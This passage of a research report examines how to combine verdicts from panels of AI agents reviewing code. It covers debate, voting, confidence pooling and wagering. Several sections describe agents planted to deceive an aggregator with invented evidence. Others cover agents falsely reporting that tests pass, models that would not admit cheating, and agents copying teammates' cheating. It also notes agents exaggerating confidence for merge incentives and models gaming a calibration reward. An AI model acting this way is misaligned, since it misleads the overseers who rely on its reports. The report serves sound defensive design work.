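An aggregator that reads arguments can lose more. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, planted deceptive agents in a *mixture of agents*, in which language models pass answers through layers. Three models answered a question, three more read those answers and wrote new ones, and a final model read the second set and composed the reply. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions on which another model judges the replies, the final model had a win rate of 38.1% alone and 49.2% with its six helpers. When Wolf and colleagues told one helper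 in the second layer to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence, the win rate dropped to 37.9%, slightly below that of the final model alone.

In their second, tougher task, the final model had to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage it could not read, and each helper saw only part of the passage. The final model got 92.8% right when all the helpers were honest and 44.3% when one was deceptive. When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive helper and all its information, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the models and the kind of deception, so in these tests a missing report did much less harm than a false one.

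These figures come from 2024 models and an aggregator that couldn't check anything itself. With a different final model and the whole passage given to every helper, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%. Published figures can't replace a test on the company's own aggregator. The agent planted in that test should be as capable as any an attacker could use. On the 805 questions, making the largest helper deceptive lowered the score by 11.3 points, compared with 7.0 or less for smaller ones.

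The instructions to the honest agents also need care. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number. Some runs included *Byzantine agents*, which may behave in any way, whether through a fault or on purpose. Even with no such agent present, mentioning that there might be one cut the rate of valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1% for the better of two models. If the company warns its agents only in the runs with a planted liar, it will blame the liar for harm that the warning caused. Berdoz and colleagues ran each of their sabotage set-ups 25 times, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a moderate loss. For 15 successes in 25 runs, the 95% interval is 41% to 77%.

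### When a false report is deceit

A false report is an error if the agent reports what its evidence led it to conclude, and deceit if it misreports strategically. Nobody can observe a language model's beliefs directly, so the designer instead checks the log for what information the agent had, and tests whether its report changes with the reward.

Suppose an agent writes that all tests pass when one has failed. If the log shows that the failure appeared hours earlier and the agent has since lost that part of the conversation, the false report is an error. Sebin and colleagues found such losses in 24% of runs by one model, GPT-OSS-120B. If the failure was still in view and the agent reports it correctly whenever it gets no reward for merges, deceit is the better explanation. An agent that never ran the tests is harder to classify. It may not have known that one would fail, but it gave a false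 account of its own work. That is serious for a company deciding whether to merge, whatever the agent intended.

Wolf and colleagues' experiment included both sincere and deliberate misreporting, though they call both deceptive. They gave some agents a wrong answer as if it were correct, and these agents argued for it unknowingly, much like the bees that Oxman and colleagues called liars. They told other agents to also attack the right answer, and allowed them to make things up. With three misreporting agents in the same positions among the six helpers, accuracy was 78.6% when the misreporting was sincere and 39.2% when it was deliberate. Deliberate misreporting did far more harm, but the aggregator couldn't have told the two kinds of agent apart by reading their messages, because both argued confidently for a wrong answer.

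An aggregator usually has only such messages, without the log or the report the agent would have written for a different reward. Asking the agent is of little use, since most of the models in the British tests would not admit to cheating. The designer can do better with the logs, but they may not be available when the agents belong to different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies the failures of such teams, in which each agent keeps its own private information, and several of these failures are not in Cemri and colleagues' list. A company that buys reviews from outside agents may have to rely on the tests that use known questions and varied rewards, which need only the reports.

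## Keeping assessments independent before reports are shared

A company that finds its nine agents making the same mistakes can change what each agent sees before it reports. Bees communicate before they settle on a site, although the simplest rule would be to cut off all communication. List and colleagues' computer model separates the dances' influence on where a scout flies from their influence on how she judges a site, to show how each affects the swarm's choice.

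### How the swarm model works

The model has 200 scouts and five nest sites with true qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. Time advances in steps. At each step a scout is either dancing for one site or idle, and all of them start idle. An idle scout visits site *j* and begins to dance for it with probability

$$p_{j,t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\pi_j + \lambda f_{j,t}$$

Here *π* is the site's base rate, the chance that a scout finds it without help, and *f* is the share of all scouts now dancing for it. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much scouts rely on dances when they decide where to fly. The base rate is 5% for every site, so a scout searching alone finds nothing 75% of the time. With *λ* at 0.8, an idle scout has a 1% chance of visiting a site that no scout is dancing for. If 40 of the 200 scouts are dancing for it, her chance rises to 17%.

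The length of her dance depends on whether she judges the site or copies other bees:

$$d = \begin{cases} q_j\,e^{T} & \text{with probability } 1-\mu \text{ (she judges the site)}\\ K\,e^{T} & \text{with probability } \mu \text{ (she copies)} \end{cases}$$

The true quality of the site is *q*, and *T* is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The constant *K* is the same for every site, so a copied dance carries no information about quality. After dancing, the scout becomes idle again. Better sites get longer dances, so more scouts are dancing for them at any moment, and more idle scouts fly there.

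List and colleagues ran each version 250 times for 300 steps. Under their strict criterion, a site won if it had more than twice as many dancers as any other site and over 20% of the scouts were dancing. With no copying (*μ* = 0), the best site won this often:

| Reliance on dances | Accurate scouts (*σ* = 0.2) | Noisy scouts (*σ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| High (*λ* = 0.8) | 246 of 250 | 199 of 250 |
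| Medium (*λ* = 0.5) | 104 of 250 | 94 of 250 |
| Low (*λ* = 0.2) | 11 of 250 | 7 of 250 |

Most of the other runs ended undecided. With accurate scouts and low reliance on dances, 238 runs ended with no site meeting the criterion, and the second-best site won once. Making the scouts noisier did much less damage than making them ignore one another. At *σ* = 1, a scout may easily dance for three times as long as it should, or a third as long, but the error stretches dances for all sites by the same average factor, so the best site's dances are still 11% longer on average than the second-best site's.

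The strict criterion exaggerates the benefit of dancing because it requires support to be concentrated. When a site needed only more dancers than any other site to win, accurate scouts chose the best one in all 250 runs at high reliance on dances and in 176 at low reliance. Following dances therefore sped up agreement and also improved the choice, though the improvement was smaller than the table suggests.

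In the run that List and colleagues illustrate with *λ* at 0.8 and every scout copying, the scouts settled on the second-worst site. In another run, they could just as easily have settled on a different one.

*Consensus formation and relative stimulus perception in quality-sensitive, interdependent agent systems* (March-Pons, Ferrero and Miguel, 2024) analyses the same model with equations for the average number of dancers. It includes an extreme case in which scouts find sites only by following dances but still judge quality for themselves. The best site still prevails if some scouts are already dancing for it, but otherwise no scout can find it.

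Agents on a panel should share where to look but not what they concluded. For example, an agent could say "Check what the new function does with an empty file" but not "The new function is unsafe", which the others could simply copy. The distinction is imperfect, since asking agents to check a function hints that something is wrong with it. And if every agent follows the same pointers, they will miss bugs elsewhere, so a designer should leave some agents to search without them.

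### What correlated errors cost

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much shared errors cost when the aggregator averages numerical estimates. Suppose *n* estimates each have error variance *s*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. As *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) sets out, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent estimates would give *s*² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the *effective panel size*, the number of independent agents whose average would be just as precise:

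$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. Ninety are worth 1.98, and no number can be worth more than 2, because the effective size approaches 1/*ρ* as the group grows.

Several researchers have measured *ρ* for language models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions from a prediction website. Kohli measured the correlation among the nine models that compared sentences. Applied to a panel of nine, their figures give these effective sizes:

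| Source of the reports | Error correlation | Nine reports are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Three companies' models, forecasting (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Different models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Nine models comparing sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Human forecasters (earlier research that Spiro cites) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 5.0 to 2.6 |

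The forecasting figure probably overstates how many flaws the models share. Spiro defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models also date from the GPT-4o generation.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, a 2026 study, is closer to code review. It had five models judge software packages and estimates that their answers were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. That estimate is probably too low, because the method counts all agreement as dependence, even when the models agree on the right answer. To avoid this, a company should calculate correlations separately for safe and unsafe changes.

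Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

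The effective size is only a rough guide to a majority vote and a poor guide to how often the whole panel fails at once. Three agents that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, could all be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none, depending on how their errors combine. Chen measured such joint failures directly and found that all 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, over twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed on the same five (7.9%). The true rate is uncertain with so few problems, but no vote or discussion that picks one of the models' answers could have solved those five.

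Joint failure was also more common when the models had to write their own answers. Chen gave models 79 science questions in both multiple-choice and written-answer form. In multiple-choice form, each question was answered correctly by at least one model, but in written form all the models failed on ten. A panel that looks diverse on a multiple-choice test may therefore look less diverse when it has to find a bug.

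### What happens when agents debate

In a *debate*, agents first answer separately, then read one another's answers and arguments and answer again, for one or more rounds. This is meant to let correct arguments persuade the agents that were wrong. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a plain vote on the first answers scored 76.9%, and the best of nine debate formats scored 73.8%.

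Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, which the code-reviewing panel can illustrate. Suppose each of the nine agents starts with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, and answers at random in that proportion. It then reads all nine answers, including its own, and adds one unit of weight for each. On average 6.3 of the nine are right, so the weight on the right answer becomes 13.3 out of 19, still 70%. The average agent is no more accurate than before, but the agents now tend to err together because they have all read the same nine answers. A second majority vote would be right about 88% of the time, down from 90.1% before the exchange.

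This explanation's weak point is that it assumes an agent only counts answers. Reading arguments should help an agent that can recognise a sound one and hurt an agent that gives in to confident nonsense. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, put 4,900 questions to five GPT-4o agents and studied those on which the agents disagreed. As a control, they asked each agent to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, and 37% of answers changed. Without this control, researchers studying debate could mistake much of that instability for persuasion. Of the answers that survived reconsideration, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer when the agent saw the others' answers but not their arguments. Those switches corrected 349 errors and introduced 295; another 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

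Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time, whether the agents had exchanged full arguments or reconsidered alone. The exchange used 57% more tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. In a further test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of the other four agents were right. Agents shown one correct answer were right 14% of the time, and those shown three were right 89% of the time. The agents largely followed the majority, which helps only when the majority is right.

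Debate also makes agreement less informative. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had groups of three small models either debate or reflect separately for the same number of rounds. Debate was at most about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. Compared with separate reflection, it raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 points, depending on the model. Over longer debates, the three agents together became nearly equivalent to one independent voter.

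Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents right after they read the others' messages. For one model, 65% of the answer changes in debate were already settled before the agent wrote any reasoning, compared with 22% in separate reflection. A reviewer reading a long justification for a changed vote may therefore be reading an argument the agent wrote after it had decided.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with them, so a panel may lose a correct answer that only one agent had. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that agents conformed more to a wrong consensus when told it came from their own group, and less when told it came from another group. This is a reason to remove names and affiliations from anything agents share. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that agents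 that had yielded to the majority still represented their original premise. An aggregator that receives only the final answers has no record of that disagreement.

Debate looks worse still after accounting for its price. Each agent has to reread the others' messages in every round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers the same tokens would buy. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, with *r* the agent's own answer as a share of the tokens in one review, the number is

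$$KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

If nine agents review a long code change in two rounds, and each answer makes up a tenth of a review's tokens, the debate uses about as many tokens as 25 separate reviews. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three small models debating for three rounds with nine separate answers from the same model. The debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, but it was no more accurate on any task and was 2.3 points worse on one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. In eight of them, the agents that did not communicate did better on average once they were allowed repeated answers or a similar budget.

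Debate sometimes beats voting. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents professional roles such as doctor and psychologist, one form of debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, against 82.4% for voting. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that requiring agents to reach a consensus generally beat voting when the models were large, but voting won when they were small. Most of the experiments that favour voting used small or older models, so stronger agents may be better at telling a good argument from a popular one. But if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, stronger agents' errors may also be more alike, leaving fewer correct dissenters to learn from.

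### When agents need to talk

In all of these comparisons, every agent had the same evidence. Talking matters more when the evidence is divided among agents. Suppose one agent can see that a code change removes a check on the size of uploaded files, and another can see that the company's server crashes on large files. Neither fact alone makes the change unsafe. If each agent votes only on what it knows, both will vote "safe", and adding more agents with the same partial views won't help.

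Psychologists call it a *hidden profile* when a group holds enough facts to find the right answer but no single member does. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts this setup for language models. All agents receive some shared facts, and each also receives facts the others lack. For comparison, a single agent receives all the facts.

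When each agent has different facts, discussion is necessary, but agents are bad at it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites results for 15 models on a benchmark that tests this. Groups with divided facts were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one agent that had all the facts. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with divided evidence, debating agents did better than a vote that used less computation, but worse than random guessing among the four options. People have similar trouble. A review of human experiments cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone already knew than on facts only one member had.

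It is therefore usually better to give every agent all the facts than to hope the important ones come up in conversation. Each agent first lists what it has found, with the file and line or the test output, and gives no verdict. The script combines the lists, and each agent then reads the combined list, checks what it can and submits its verdict without seeing the others'. This separates finding from judging, as the bees do when they choose a site. A company should test the method against a plain vote before relying on it. It won't work when agents belong to different owners who may not share their data, and a false entry on the list can mislead all nine agents at once.

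### Sealed reports, different models and different evidence

A *sealed report* is one an agent submits before it can see any other agent's answer. The script stores all nine reports and releases them only after the last one arrives. Sealing has to cover every route by which a verdict could leak, such as shared memory, comments in the code or a common record of submissions like the one in Vaid's experiments, where agents copied their teammates' cheating. Sealing uses few extra tokens, but the panel has to wait for its slowest agent, and several agents may spend time on the same dead end. It also doesn't correct errors the agents learned in training.

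Using different models addresses some of those errors, but choosing them by brand is unreliable. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel's effective size fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same difficult items. A company should instead test candidate models on questions with known answers and pick accurate ones that fail on different questions.

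The models' accuracy matters as much as how different they are. In Chen's tests, combining three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But when Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality, the majority vote on the harder questions was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member, since two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Using different models also adds suppliers to pay and systems to maintain, so a company with one clearly superior model may do better to use it alone.

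Small changes to a single model are easier but add little independence. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and increased the randomness of the output, and the effective size stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Asking one model again adds the least. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

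Another option is to give the agents different evidence. One agent might read the changed code, another run it on unusual inputs, and a third search for similar changes that caused trouble. Even if all three are the same model, a misleading code comment is less likely to affect the one that only runs the program. But each agent then has less evidence, so its verdict may be less accurate, and dividing the evidence too finely creates a hidden profile. A reasonable compromise is to give every agent the code change and vary the tools and additional material.

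A company can still let its agents talk after they have submitted sealed reports, and decide from its own tests whether to use the second set of answers. Let *a* be the share of wrong agents that discussion corrects, and *b* the share of right agents that it misleads. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that, if these rates are constant, discussion lowers the average agent's accuracy whenever that accuracy starts above

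$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If discussion corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 20% of the right ones, it lowers accuracy whenever more than 60% of agents start out right. Accuracy of 70% would fall to 65%, even though discussion is more likely to correct a wrong agent than to mislead a right one. In practice, Hao and colleagues' results show that these rates depend on how many of the other agents are right, so the company should also compare the majority votes before and after discussion, which it can do only if it has kept the sealed reports.

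## Weighing stated confidence and scoring it when the truth comes out

A plain vote ignores how sure each agent was. Suppose a company asks six agents for the probability that a code change is unsafe, and blocks any change that is more likely unsafe than safe. Half of its past changes were unsafe, so the agents start from even odds. Five say 30% and one says 99%. Three common ways of combining these reports give 30%, 41.5% and 59%, so the company would block the change only under the third.

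### Combining six stated probabilities

The *mean* is the sum of the reports divided by six, or 41.5%. The *median* is the point halfway between the middle two reports, or 30%.

The third method uses *odds*, the probability that the change is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. A report of 30% means odds of about 0.43, and 99% means odds of 99. The aggregator multiplies the six:

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^5 \times \frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 1.43, \qquad \frac{1.43}{1+1.43} \approx 0.59$$

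Statisticians usually describe this as adding *log-odds*, because multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms. Each 30% report contributes −0.85 and the 99% report contributes +4.60, so one agent outweighs five. Log-odds have no upper limit, so an agent can gain more weight just by adding nines:

| The sixth agent says | Median | Mean | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 36.7% | 3% |
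| 99% | 30% | 41.5% | 59% |
| 99.9% | 30% | 41.7% | 94% |
| 99.99% | 30% | 41.7% | 99.3% |

When agents combine reports by adding log-odds, one that claims 100% determines the result whatever the others report. Capping every report is a simple precaution. With a cap of 95%, the combined estimate is 22%.

### When each method is right

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) identifies when each method is exact. Adding log-odds is exact when every report is well calibrated, all the agents start from the same base rate and their evidence is independent. If two such agents start from even odds and each report 80%, the combined probability is 94%, because each has found separate evidence, whereas the mean would still be 80%.

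Each report already includes the base rate, so multiplying the odds counts it several times. With *n* reports and a base rate *π*, the corrected odds are

$$\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)^{n-1}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The correction is zero when the base rate is 50%. But if only 30% of the company's changes were unsafe, an agent that says 30% would have found no evidence either way. The five agents that said 30% should then not affect the total, and the right answer would be 99%. A company that adds log-odds therefore has to know the base rate and tell the agents.

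The mean is right when each report describes a different possible situation and only one of them is real. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which may refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If each of the six agents had assumed a different server set-up, and all six set-ups were equally likely, the mean of 41.5% would be correct. In Tammet and colleagues' simulations of two agents, adding log-odds where the mean was correct scored worse than ignoring both reports and always answering 50%.

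Agents that read the same code fall somewhere between these cases. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that an average of differing forecasts doesn't behave like a forecast based on all the forecasters' information, and that it needs *extremizing*, or pushing further from the middle. Agents with overlapping information need less extremizing. If their evidence is normally distributed and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the aggregator should divide the summed log-odds by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, the same factor that determines the effective panel size. With six agents and a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured, this reduces the 59% from summing the log-odds to 53%. Dividing by *n* instead gives the average log-odds, which here is equivalent to 51%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that this average typically does better than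 the mean probability on real forecasts.

Neither division can move the answer to the other side of 50%, so the agent that said 99% still decides the outcome. One divisor also doesn't suit every pattern of shared evidence. When Tammet and colleagues gave two simulated agents one shared observation and a private observation each, no single divisor recovered the right probability.

The median protects against a few wild reports. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues asked language models to estimate quantities such as how many marbles fit in a cup, and the median of repeated answers was more accurate than the mean. But the median fails when the agent with the outlying report knows something the others don't. If the sixth agent ran the code and watched it delete a customer's files, 99% is reasonable and taking the median discards it. The company can't tell from the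 six numbers alone whether the outlier is mistaken or well informed, so it also needs the agent's evidence or past record.

Sometimes the choice of method doesn't affect the decision. If a human review costs a fifth as much as a bad merge, the company should review any change with more than a 20% chance of being unsafe, and this change would go to a reviewer under all three methods.

### Correcting confidence from past records

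If the sixth agent is right only 70% of the time when it claims 99%, treating its report as 70% lowers the log-odds result from 59% to 3%. Estimating a separate correction for every confidence level takes many past cases, so a simple curve is often more practical. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares several, including *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of the stated confidence *c* by a constant *T*, and *Platt scaling*, which multiplies them by *a* and adds *b*:

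$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat c) = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \operatorname{logit}(\hat c) = a\operatorname{logit}(c) + b$$

Here logit means log-odds. The company chooses the constants that best fit the agent's record. A *T* of 5.4 turns 99% into 70% and 90% into 60%.

As long as *T* and *a* are positive, neither curve changes the order of an agent's answers from least to most confident. If an agent claims 95% on every change and is right 70% of the time, the curve lowers every claim to 70%. The agent is then calibrated, but its confidence still doesn't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. Real models come close to this. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that their stated confidences bunch on a few values, and that right and wrong answers get the same values.

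A correction can also stop working when the questions change. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier of harmful text. Its developers tested it on text from a new source using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Platt scaling fitted on the old data raised the score only from 0.178 to 0.218. Choosing new cut-offs on the new text raised it to 0.603, though this figure is inflated because the developers chose and tested the cut-offs on the same examples. Temperature scaling helped a later version. On a different model, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling removed only part of the overconfidence on unfamiliar questions.

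If a company now receives more large changes, but its agents are as reliable on each size of change as before, it can give more weight to its old records on large changes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that this reweighting works only if the old records cover the new cases and the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes. Neither condition is likely to hold if the company moves from websites to software for medical devices. It then needs new cases with known answers, and until it has them, taking the median is safer than adding log-odds.

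### Rules that reward the true belief

A *scoring rule* charges an agent according to how far its report was from the outcome, where 1 means the change was unsafe and 0 that it was safe. The rule is *proper* if the agent expects the lowest charge when it reports what it believes. Let *p* be the agent's belief and *r* its report. Under squared error, also called the *Brier score*, the expected charge is

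$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The agent can't avoid the first term, which comes from its own uncertainty. The second term is zero only when the report equals the belief, so squared error is proper.

Absolute error looks just as reasonable, but its expected charge, *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, is a straight line in *r*. The cheapest report is therefore at one end of the scale. The table shows the expected charges for a belief of 0.7, along with those of the *logarithmic score*, which charges minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened:

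| Report | Squared error | Absolute error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | 0.42 | **0.61** |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | **0.30** | infinite |

Under absolute error, even an agent that is only 51% sure does best to claim certainty.

The two proper rules differ most near 0 and 1. Suppose an agent reports a 0.1% risk for changes that are unsafe 2% of the time. Understating the risk adds only 0.0004 to its average squared error but 0.04 to its average logarithmic score. A company that blocks changes with more than a 1% risk should therefore prefer the logarithmic score, with a cap so that a single mistake can't produce an infinite penalty.

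A proper rule guarantees honesty only if the agent cares about nothing except its score. Suppose *r* is now the reported probability that a change is *safe*, and the agent gains *b* for each unit of it, perhaps because its developer is paid for merges. With squared error multiplied by a stake *S*, the agent maximises

$$br - S(r-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = p + \frac{b}{2S}$$

up to the maximum of 1. With a stake of 1 and *b* at 0.2, an agent that believes 0.7 reports 0.8. Raising the stake tenfold shrinks the exaggeration from 0.1 to 0.01. No finite stake removes it, and the company may not know how large *b* is. Even 0.01 matters near certainty, because moving from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the odds that the aggregator multiplies. The logarithmic score helps here. At the same tenfold stake, it would cut the exaggeration at 0.98 to about 0.0004.

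The company also has to learn the truth. A bug in a merged change usually shows up eventually, but a blocked change never runs, so an agent could call everything unsafe to avoid being scored. The company can prevent this by inspecting a random sample of the changes it blocks. Questions whose answers never become known need different rules.

### Training models to state what they believe

Developers can also use a scoring rule to train a model. In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, the model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model loses nothing by guessing confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted the squared error from its reward:

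$$R = z - (q - z)^2, \qquad z = 1 \text{ if the answer is right and } 0 \text{ if it is wrong}$$

A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, with one or both often removed. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training. Its *calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similarly confident answers, fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

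On six unfamiliar question sets, the error was still 0.21. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and found a similar pattern. They also tested their own reward, which accounts for the model's confidence in both its reasoning and its answer.

| Calibration error | Before training | Ordinary training | Damani's reward | Lee and Lee's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, familiar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | – |
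| Damani and colleagues, unfamiliar questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | – |
| Lee and Lee, familiar questions | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Lee and Lee, unfamiliar questions | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

In both studies, ordinary training made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions. The new rewards more than halved the calibration error, but the remaining error of about 20 percentage points is still too large for adding log-odds to be safe. Both studies also used small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

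Damani and colleagues then had their model answer each question several times. Weighting the answers by the model's stated confidence was more accurate than taking a plain majority, which supports using confidence as a weight when the agent has a reason to state it honestly. The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

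The reward for a right answer is essential because, with squared error alone, a model can give a deliberately wrong answer, claim 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a small model was trained on squared error alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions.

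Giving calibration too much weight can cause the same problem on hard questions. If the reward subtracts *k* times the squared error, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right expects

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

When *k* is 1, this is *p*², which always rises with accuracy. When *k* is 2, it is negative if *p* is below one half, so the model scores higher by giving up. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, setting *k* to 2 cut accuracy from 21% to 10% on hard questions and from 63% to 53% on easy ones. The code-reviewing panel can avoid the problem by asking each agent for a single number, the probability that the change is unsafe, because "safe, 0% sure" then means the same as "unsafe, 100% sure".

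Training also works poorly when a model starts out using only a few confidence values, because it rarely tries the others and so is rarely rewarded for them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addressed this with an extra round of training before reinforcement learning, which improved calibration under all five methods tested.

### Letting agents stake on their reports

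An agent that knows when it has an advantage could tell the aggregator how much weight to give it. Asking for a weight directly invites exaggeration, so a *wagering mechanism* makes the agent stake something on its report. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed one for language models and named it WALLA. Each agent submits a prediction and a wager *w*, and the aggregator averages the predictions using the wagers as weights. Once the truth is known, the agent receives

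$$w\,(s - B - c\,w)$$

where *s* is the agent's own score under a proper rule, with higher scores being better. *B* is the average score of the other agents, weighted by their wagers, and *c* is a constant that makes large wagers progressively more expensive.

The agent's prediction affects only *s*, so it does best to report its true belief whatever the others do and however much it has wagered. Its best wager is its expected lead over the others, *s* − *B*, divided by 2*c*. If it expects to trail them, it should wager nothing, which leaves it with no influence. Under the earlier mechanism in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014), the best wager was either nothing or the maximum, which gave the aggregator much less information.

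Wagering can give the most confident agent extra influence, which is a weakness in the case of the six agents from the beginning of this section. If *c* is 0.5, as Luo and colleagues set it, *s* is one minus the squared error, and each agent correctly guesses what the others will do, then the agent that believes 99% wagers 0.48 and the five that believe 30% wager 0.19 each. The wager-weighted average is 53%, compared with a plain mean of 41.5%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident models may wager too much.

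The payouts correct this only over time. The confident agent gains 0.12 if the change is unsafe and loses 0.54 if it is safe. If the agent is right 70% of the time, it loses about 0.08 per question on average, so it has a reason to wager less in future.

In the experiments, each model had a small added network that learned from past payouts how much to wager. One test gave eight copies of the same model a medical question, but only one copy received the relevant research abstract. Averaging all eight equally gave the right answer 67.2% of the time, weighting by the models' own certainty 76.9%, and WALLA 87.1%. WALLA nearly matched the copy with the abstract, which was right about 87.6% of the time by itself, because the other copies had learned to wager little.

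In a synthetic forecasting task, the evidence often made the informed model less sure. Weighting by certainty therefore gave more weight to the uninformed copies and did worse than an equal average, while WALLA did far better than either. The results were less impressive when four different models had the same information. WALLA was right on 81.2% of medical exam questions, compared with 79.8% for the best single model, but it was slightly less accurate than the best model on general knowledge.

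These tests show that models can learn when to wager, but not whether they would lie. Luo and colleagues kept the models' predictions fixed, and their proof of honesty assumes that an agent cares only about its expected payout. An agent whose developer profits from merges might accept losses to gain influence, as it would under a plain scoring rule.

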